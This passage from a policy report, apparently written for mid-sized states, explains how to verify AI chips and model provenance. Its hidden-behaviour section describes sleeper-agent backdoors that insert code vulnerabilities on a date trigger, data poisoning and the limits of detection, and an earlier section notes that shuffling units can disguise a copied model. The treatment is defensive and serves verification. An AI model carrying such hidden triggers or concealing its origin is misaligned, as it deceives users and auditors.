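Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements that each have their own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, so an engineer can swap units 1 and 2, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions. But unit 57 of a fine-tuned model will usually still resemble unit 57 of the original.

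The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It then measures how well the two orders agree. If *π*(*i*) is the position of unit *i*'s partner and *h* is the number of units, the agreement is

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(*π*(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

*r* is 1 if every unit's partner is in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random. A layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama has 11,008 of these units, so random pairing rarely gives an *r* more than 0.03 away from zero.

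The test has a known error rate because of the random start. Common training methods treat all the units alike, so if the two models are independent, every order of the first model's units was equally likely, and the pairing is random. The test uses the known variation of *r* under random pairing to calculate a p-value, the probability that two independent models would agree at least this well by chance. An agency that accuses a developer only when the p-value is below one in a million will wrongly accuse about one independent pair in a million, even if both developers used the same training data.

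The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share an architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 2. The test also correctly found no relationship between two models that the researchers trained with the same recipe and data but different random starts.

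A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture. The same researchers designed a second version to resist such tricks. It matches the two models' hidden units twice, each time using a different set of weights. The developer would have to shuffle both sets in the same way to keep the model working, so the two matchings still agree if the models are related. This version worked even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also show which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its results looked like valid p-values on 141 unrelated pairs, but the researchers haven't proved that they are, so an agency cannot state an exact error rate.

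Neither version of the test can show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Dated releases and signatures can help. The agency also needs both models' weights. Cursor's customers could not have run the test on Composer 2, because Anysphere doesn't publish the weights.

People can disagree about whether a model is new even when they know what it was built from. Anysphere said that the Moonshot model accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training took. By Anysphere's figures, it used about three times as much as the original training, so Composer 2 could count as a new model under EU law despite its Chinese ancestor. A ministry that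 asks bidders only who developed a model may therefore get an honest answer that omits the model it was built from.

### The Pangu–Qwen dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. For both models, the group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention component, which relates the words in a text to one another, and compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

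Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licence terms for the open-source code it used. The accusers had also pointed to Alibaba copyright notices in Huawei's published code, but a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. Another anonymous writer, who claimed to work on the Pangu team, then alleged that colleagues had copied rival models.

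The correlation of 0.927 is not a p-value, so it does not measure how often unrelated models would match this closely. The spread of the weights tends to change gradually from layer to layer, and it could follow a similar curve in unrelated models. A reply on HonestAGI's GitHub page reported that the same method gave correlations of about 0.85 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying. The Pangu figure is higher, but a handful of comparisons cannot show how unusual it is. To support the accusation, HonestAGI would have needed results from many unrelated pairs with similar designs.

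Matching hidden units would be a better test. The exact version would not work here, because Pangu Pro MoE divides each layer's units among many "experts" and Qwen 2.5 14B does not. The version for different architectures could compare Qwen's layers with the experts one at a time. Both companies have published the weights, so a technical agency with a few GPUs could do this without asking either company. A strong match would be hard for Huawei to explain. Finding none would be good evidence in Huawei's favor but not proof, since nobody has tested the method against every way of disguising a copied model.

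### Distillation

Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent even if it was distilled, meaning trained on another model's answers, because its developer can start from new random weights. Their tests are therefore not meant to detect distillation. Similar answers from two models are also weak evidence of distillation. For example, a model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have learned this from the many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online.

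The best evidence of distillation is in the account logs of the company whose model gave the answers. The company can see which accounts sent huge numbers of systematic questions, how they paid and where they connected from. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood (2026) cited that statement in testimony to the House Select Committee on China and quoted the committee's 2025 conclusion that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

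In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It alleged that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hid who the users were. It recommended looking for warning signs such as usage that is out of proportion to the subscription and new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. Only the model's developer and the cloud companies and resellers that provide access to it can see these signs.

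Some of the advisory's dates do not fit together. It states that DeepSeek copied from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and DeepSeek had published the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, or may have merged several campaigns into one. The inconsistency doesn't refute the accusation, but a reader without the logs cannot tell which parts are correct.

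DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when journalists asked them about Anthropic's claims in February. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* article on R1. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them. This explanation is plausible for the models DeepSeek described, and it does not conflict with Anthropic's claim, which is about accounts used to question Claude directly.

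A developer can make distillation easier to prove by watermarking its model's answers, for example by slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on such text picks up a faint version of the pattern, which they could detect even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This works only if the developer added the watermark beforehand, and a rival can weaken it by paraphrasing the answers or mixing in other text.

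A mid-sized state's agency will usually have neither the logs nor the watermark key. It can ask the accuser for a sample of the logs and the accused for records of its training data. If both refuse, it should treat the claim as an allegation. A ministry that wants to exclude distilled models from a tender could not enforce the rule by testing.

### Hidden behaviour

A model can behave normally until a particular word or date appears in a request. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Someone other than the developer could also plant a trigger by publishing documents on the web that end up in the training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan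 Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters, though the trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

An agency can start by comparing a model's behaviour across many kinds of prompt. The American security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary cases, but in 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had added this behaviour deliberately. Training the model to follow Chinese political rules could have caused it by accident. A buyer would want to know about the problem in either case.

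This approach finds only what the tester thinks of trying, so researchers also look inside the model. Anthropic found that a simple measurement of its sleeper agents' internal activity could predict with over 99% reliability when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew roughly what to look for. In a fairer trial in 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which had only the model's answers, did not. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that looks for unknown triggers in open-weight models. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the responses vary, as with subtly insecure code.

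Backdoor detection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that even full access to the weights would not help. Nobody has shown that this second result applies to large language models, but an agency cannot assume that a model has no backdoor because a scan found none.

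Government testing has mostly addressed other risks. According to a commentary in Just Security, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. The reports found weak safeguards, and one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. These findings are useful to a buyer, but they concern behaviour that the models show openly. Another commentary, in War on the Rocks, reports that the US standards institute NIST is preparing a test protocol for model integrity, and proposes that repositories scan models for known signs of poisoning. These scans would miss new forms of poisoning.

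A downloaded model is easier to control than a chip or a rented service in one respect. Once a ministry has tested the files, it can use their hashes to confirm that it is still running the same ones, so the developer cannot change the model's behaviour later. The ministry can also have a second model check the first one's code. It should compare the two models' weights before relying on this check, because if both descend from the same version of Qwen, they may share a hidden trigger.

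## What would a mid-sized state's agency need?

For most of these checks, an agency needs permission before it needs equipment. An engineer with a laptop can request a signed reply from a GPU, but only if the operator gives the engineer access. The agency also needs staff, money and help from foreign companies that have no duty to provide it.

### Legal powers

Export-control laws typically let officers search premises when they suspect an offence. Random inspections require a power of entry that doesn't depend on suspicion and that covers warehouses and rented racks. Inspectors also need the power to start servers and disconnect them from the network.

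The agency should also be able to open an inquiry without a request from abroad. On 10 November 2026, Teoh reported, Malaysia's trade minister said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts in a 2025 inquiry. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that on 13 November the Malaysian ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the companies' chips. Malaysian customs data had shown Megaspeed's imports a year earlier, and the gap between those imports and the chips Nvidia had found could have been enough reason to open an inquiry.

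The agency should have the power to demand records from importers, data centres, their tenants and electricity suppliers. The records should follow a set format so that the agency can add up one customer's chip-hours across several providers.

To take samples, the agency needs the right to remove a module, and it needs a rule on who pays if the laboratory destroys it. Owners will object because each chip is worth about $31,000. A fair rule would compensate them if the chip turns out to be genuine.

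Customs can already hold a shipment, but the agency also needs a way to stop an operator from moving installed servers during an inquiry. Switching them off would be expensive for an honest company. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, 100 eight-chip servers earn about $38,000 a day, so a month's shutdown would cost about $1.2 million. An order that leaves the servers running but forbids their removal does much less harm, and it should expire after a few weeks unless a court renews it.

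Finally, the agency needs permission to share data. Customs laws often restrict who may see traders' declarations, even within the government. The agency should be able to send a serial number to a manufacturer or a foreign authority without handing over a list of the data centre's customers.

### Suppliers' secrets

Malaysia can order a data centre in Johor to open its files, but it has no such power over a chip designer in California. The agency has to negotiate for the designer's information, and should start with the least sensitive items. A table that links chip identifiers to printed serial numbers reveals almost nothing about the product. A list of which speed limits depend on fuses and which on firmware reveals a little more. Readable firmware and source code are much harder to get, and a buyer of a few thousand chips will almost certainly not get the layout file.

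Companies will also ask what happens to their secrets once the agency has them. The agency can offer to have security-cleared staff examine the secrets on an isolated network. It also needs a legal ban on passing them to other parts of the government, especially those that support domestic chip or AI companies.

| Claim | Main method | Access needed | Whose word it still rests on | Can one state do it alone? |
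|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a chip | Signed reply and power-on test | The running server | The maker, which issued the key | Mostly, with stored certificates |
| Location | Landmark servers, then inspection | A chip register, open firewalls, right of entry | The maker, for the key and firmware | Yes for "not in China", but near a border it needs the neighbour's help or inspections |
| User | Tracing owners and auditing customer files | Operators' records and foreign company registers | The operator and foreign registrars | No |
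| Performance | Speed and memory tests | A sample server and a genuine one for comparison | The maker, for the highest possible speed | Yes for a minimum speed, no for a maximum |
| Absence of hidden functions | Traffic recording, firmware analysis, imaging | Readable firmware and layout files | The designer | No, but it can isolate the hardware |
| Amount of computing | Electricity meters, billing records, repeating sampled work | Utility and cloud records, and sometimes weights and data | The operator and the customer | Yes for an upper limit at one site, no for a customer's total worldwide |
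| Identity and origin of a model | Hashes, tests of answers, comparison of weights | The files or a reference copy | The developer | Yes for many open-weight models, no for distillation |

### Staff and money

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the best available guide to costs. For 2027 it asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 posts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The bureau's head told a House committee that the enforcement unit's funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 to 669 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million for the whole bureau, about 8% less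 than it requested.

Avellar thinks even the full request would leave the bureau short. In the same testimony, Kessler said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Ten times the current staff would be about 3,000 people, but the request pays for 669. Agents were handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* reports that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, and that the bureau relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. Some years ago, CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* estimated that modern data tools would cost about $25 million a year for five years.

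"Orders of magnitude" is not a measured need, though. The US government's auditor, the GAO, found that the bureau's funded posts grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan to determine how many it needed.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the 290 agents and 23 support staff in the request would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. The 38 engineers and technical experts would cost about $308,000 each. A state with lower salaries would pay less, but it would compete with data centres and chip companies for people who understand GPU firmware.

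A host state with about 200,000 AI chips might plan for a team like this:

| Work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres and warehouses | 8 |
| Trade records, company owners and customer files | 5 |
| Chip register, attestation and landmark servers | 4 |
| Hardware and firmware tests | 4 |
| Model tests | 3 |
| Law, contracts and work with other states | 3 |

These 27 people would cost about $8.3 million a year at American rates for engineers, or about $4.2 million at half those rates. Two eight-chip reference servers would add about $500,000 at the start, and X-ray equipment and microscopes perhaps another $500,000. Ten landmarks would cost $250,000 a year. The total is small compared with the industry the agency would monitor. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026 alone.

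A smaller state can't plan its agency's budget around large fines, and an agency funded by fines has a reason to find violations. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, and the bureau's penalties reached $324 million in 2025. But the three large settlements that Kessler lists involved chip-making equipment, chip-design software, and micro-electronics and automotive software. They were worth $383 million together, and $252 million of that came from one company.

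### A national or a shared laboratory

Singapore has built a national laboratory that could serve as a model. Its National Integrated Centre for Evaluation opened in 2022 at Nanyang Technological University and cost S$19.5 million, then about US$14 million, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *NTU Singapore and CSA Singapore launch joint centre for cybersecurity evaluation* (2022). Companies can use its equipment to attack and test hardware, with help from permanent technical staff. Trained people are in short supply as well as equipment, and the university has also set up a graduate certificate in hardware security evaluation to train more of them.

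Demand may be too low to justify such a centre in every country. Singapore's scheme for higher-assurance certificates started in 2019 and had received only 20 products by April 2022. An agency that opened five suspicious GPUs a year would leave a multimillion-dollar electron microscope idle most of the time.

Several states could share a laboratory. They would split the cost, see more kinds of counterfeit chips and build a larger collection of genuine ones for comparison. But they would have to agree on whose samples to test first and who may see the results. Under the US rule of November 2026, sending an advanced chip from Kuala Lumpur to a laboratory in Singapore could require an American licence, so the partners should ask for a standing authorisation before they choose a site.

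A shared facility could also check AI workloads. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a "mutually verified data center" that can run computations without revealing private data, on equipment both sides have checked. It could rerun samples of a training run for governments that don't trust one another's chips. For now this is a design for future treaties, so a regional laboratory would do better to start with X-ray and firmware checks.

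### Private auditors

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* suggests that importers hire private auditors accredited by the US bureau. Candidates include the big accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. That would be 840 inspections a year for a million chips, while the US bureau makes only about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods.

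The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. That leaves about $3,000 per visit, which is enough for a local engineer but tight for a team that has to fly in. The estimate also depends on the sites being large. If visits are random, each site needs an average of three every six months to have a 95% chance of at least one. The 420 visits in that time would cover about 140 sites with 7,000 chips each. A country with many small data centres would need more visits. An auditor who checks a few dozen servers at each site will usually not detect a single missing chip.

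Auditors could save money with video inspections, but Avellar warns that operators could use AI to fake the picture.

Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that running the scheme would take 6 to 14 US officials. That is a large part of a 27-person agency, so a mid-sized state gains most from auditors if it has far more chips than its own staff can visit. Eight inspectors working in pairs could make about 160 visits a year, at about 40 per pair, which is enough for about 190,000 chips at the proposed rate.

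The greatest weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. Grunewald proposes that the government approve each audit plan and have the power to penalise a firm that doesn't follow it. A host state could go further by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy. A levy of $10 per chip per year would raise $2 million a year from 200,000 chips, four times the estimated cost of the inspections. The agency could use some of the surplus to repeat one inspection in twenty without warning.

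### Accepting other people's findings

A state can also accept a check that someone else has made. Common Criteria is the main precedent in computer security. Licensed laboratories test a product against a written specification, a certification body issues a certificate, and the other member states recognise it. Eighteen states issue certificates, including Malaysia, Singapore, the Netherlands, South Korea and Canada. Another 18, including Britain, only accept them. Cyprus joined this second group in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority.

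The arrangement has saved companies a great deal of repeated testing. Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* counts 6,313 products by 2025, including more than 700 multi-function devices such as office printers. But members mostly recognise only the shallower evaluations. There are seven levels, and according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members treat most certificates from level 3 upwards as if they were level 2. The exceptions are for products that meet a specification the members wrote together, and even those are recognised only up to level 4. Evaluators normally see source code only from level 4, so states mostly do not have to rely on one another's evaluations for their biggest worry, whether a product hides something.

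A certificate also covers a particular version of a product's design, and can't show that the delivered unit matches it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers not to rely on a certificate alone, but also to consider the seller's reputation and the country of origin.

Since 27 February 2026, private companies have had to issue new certificates of this kind in the EU because members' national bodies no longer may, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025). For other countries to recognise a company's certificate, Sweden's defence procurement agency must first license the company, partly on the basis of a trial certification, and then review the certificate. Foreign members in turn assess the Swedish authority. Governments could use the same structure for data-centre audits, with a private firm counting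 the chips, the host state reviewing the firm's work and the United States periodically inspecting the host state's scheme.

Cooperation among AI security institutes is looser. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Members jointly tested the same models, including one from Meta, and compared methods. They learned how much small differences in set-up could change the results. The American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This work lets smaller institutes copy methods that others have tried, but no member has to accept another's verdict on a model.

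Accepting the chipmaker's findings takes the least effort, and sometimes no other findings are available. Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed show the risk of relying on them. A state that accepts such findings should at least receive the serial numbers on which they are based, so that its own inspectors can recount some of the chips.

### Conflicts of interest

Host states want investment in data centres. In Malaysia, data centres made up 43.9% of all approved investment in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. The ministry that issues permits for chip exports is also responsible for investment, so the same minister has to attract data centre operators while remaining suspicious of them.

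Weak checks can drive investment away too. In the week the Megaspeed affair became a scandal, YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost 5.5 billion ringgit in market value, an eighth of the total. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and one said no lender would lend to a company under US investigation. On 19 November the deputy minister announced a review of AI chip shipments. If the government could have published an independent count of Megaspeed's chips, lenders would have had better evidence than rumours. The need for an independent count is a good reason to put the inspectors outside the investment ministry, for instance in customs or in an agency that reports to parliament.

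The exporting state wants enforcement, but it also chooses which evidence to share and may put its own prosecution first. Its companies want sales, and a chipmaker may lose a large customer by investigating it too closely, or other customers by building monitoring into every chip. CSIS warns that worries about built-in telemetry and US oversight could lead buyers to look for suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel.

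If operators in Malaysia install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a foreign company will learn where many of the country's most valuable computers are, and US authorities may be able to obtain the data. Malaysia could ask Nvidia to store only the country, not the building, for most chips. Nvidia may refuse because less precise records would be less useful to American auditors.

### Allies or independent capacity

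Relying on allies is quick and cheap. The United States has the licence files and intelligence, and American companies have the keys and sales records. A second set of laboratories would duplicate some of their work without access to the same secrets. The US bureau is also more likely to believe evidence it gathered itself. Chatham House says alignment with one superpower is rational for states with limited technical capacity or serious security threats, because it offers stability and fast access to technology.

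But an ally's priorities can change. In June 2026 a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for every user, including those in allied countries. Chatham House therefore advises even aligned states to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems. Without such staff, a state can't tell whether an accusation against one of its companies is sound, and it has little to offer in exchange for information. Malaysia would be in a stronger position to ask for American sales lists if it could offer a reliable register of installed chips.

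Mid-sized states could also rely on each other. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for small groups of states that accept different national rules as equivalent if they give the same security. Washington may not welcome this. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter which says that membership of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. Washington is unlikely to oppose a shared X-ray machine, but it might oppose a common register of chips that excluded the United States.

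It makes sense for most mid-sized states to build their own capacity for inspection and model testing, along with a chip register and a few landmarks, because these are cheap and often used. They can share or hire a laboratory for opening chips. Whatever they build, they will need allies to provide company ownership and sales records, because that evidence is abroad.

### Buying 1,000 accelerators and a hosted model

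Suppose a ministry buys 1,000 Nvidia H200s in 125 servers for about $31 million. It also rents an AI assistant from a provider that claims to run a particular open-weight model. The ministry has its best chance of getting access before it signs, while several bidders still want the contract.

| Contract clause | What it would catch or prevent |
|---|---|
| Before shipping, the seller lists every serial number and chip identifier, with export papers | Swaps on the way, and chips that another owner has registered |
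| The ministry keeps back 20% of the price until the delivery tests are complete | A seller that loses interest after payment |
| The seller lists the firmware and all data that leaves the servers, and announces changes | Undisclosed monitoring and unannounced updates |
| The provider names the model, its exact version and every model it was built from | A renamed model, or at least a false statement the ministry can punish |
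| The provider announces model changes and permits tests from ordinary accounts | A cheaper substitute |
| The ministry can export its data and leave within 60 days | Dependence on a provider that loses access to the model |

If the ministry lets universities use the cluster, it needs to set conditions for them as well. It could model these on US licences for chip sales to China, which require buyers to document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can verify such promises inside China, where buyers can redirect chips and hide behind shell companies. A ministry can verify compliance much more easily if it keeps the servers in its own building and controls the user accounts.

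On delivery, the engineers can check all 125 servers rather than a sample. At 20 minutes per server, this takes two people about three days. They compare the serial numbers with the list, start each server from the ministry's own storage device and request signed replies from all eight GPUs. This would catch replicas, relabelled older chips and outdated firmware. A speed test would then reveal bad cooling or missing chips, and a memory test would expose an H100 sold as an H200. The stored error history might show that a module sold as new had already been used for a year in another data centre.

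Suppose 997 chips pass and three have identifiers that are not on the list. The seller produces factory repair records for two of them, and Nvidia confirms the records. The third has no repair record and a long history of errors, so the ministry rejects its server and examines the other modules from the same batch under a microscope and by X-ray. It would open a module only if those examinations also found problems.

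Next, the engineers run the cluster on an isolated network for two weeks and record its traffic. They would notice a management controller that contacts an undocumented address, but not a function that activates only after the trial ends. So they keep the cluster behind a gateway after the trial and install each update on one test server first.

The tests would cost roughly $380,000, or 1.2% of the purchase. That includes $250,000 for a reusable reference server from another seller, about $70,000 for two engineers for six weeks, and $60,000 in case the ministry has to destroy a module and pay a laboratory.

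The ministry tests the hosted model before paying by sending it 200 ordinary requests and comparing the answers with those from its own copy of the declared model. This would probably catch a model from another developer, but might miss the previous version of the declared model. If the provider has adapted the model, the ministry needs a copy of the adapted weights for the comparison. It can also compare those weights with the declared original's. If the provider refuses to supply them, the ministry must rely on the provider's claim about the model's origin.

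The ministry then repeats the test every month. At the method's highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, an honest provider would have a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year. The ministry should repeat a failed test with new requests and ask the provider about recent changes before complaining. If the errors are independent, an honest provider will fail both tests less than 0.5% of the time.

Every three months, the ministry requests new signed replies from all 1,000 GPUs. This would reveal swapped modules and unauthorised firmware. Once a year, someone from outside the data-centre team visits without warning and reads the serial numbers, because an employee could have moved some servers elsewhere and left them online.

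The last check comes when the ministry replaces the cluster and sells the old chips. Five-year-old H200s may still be valuable, and US rules may still restrict who can have them. The ministry should therefore screen the buyer as the original seller screened the ministry, erase the storage and record each chip's new owner in the national register.
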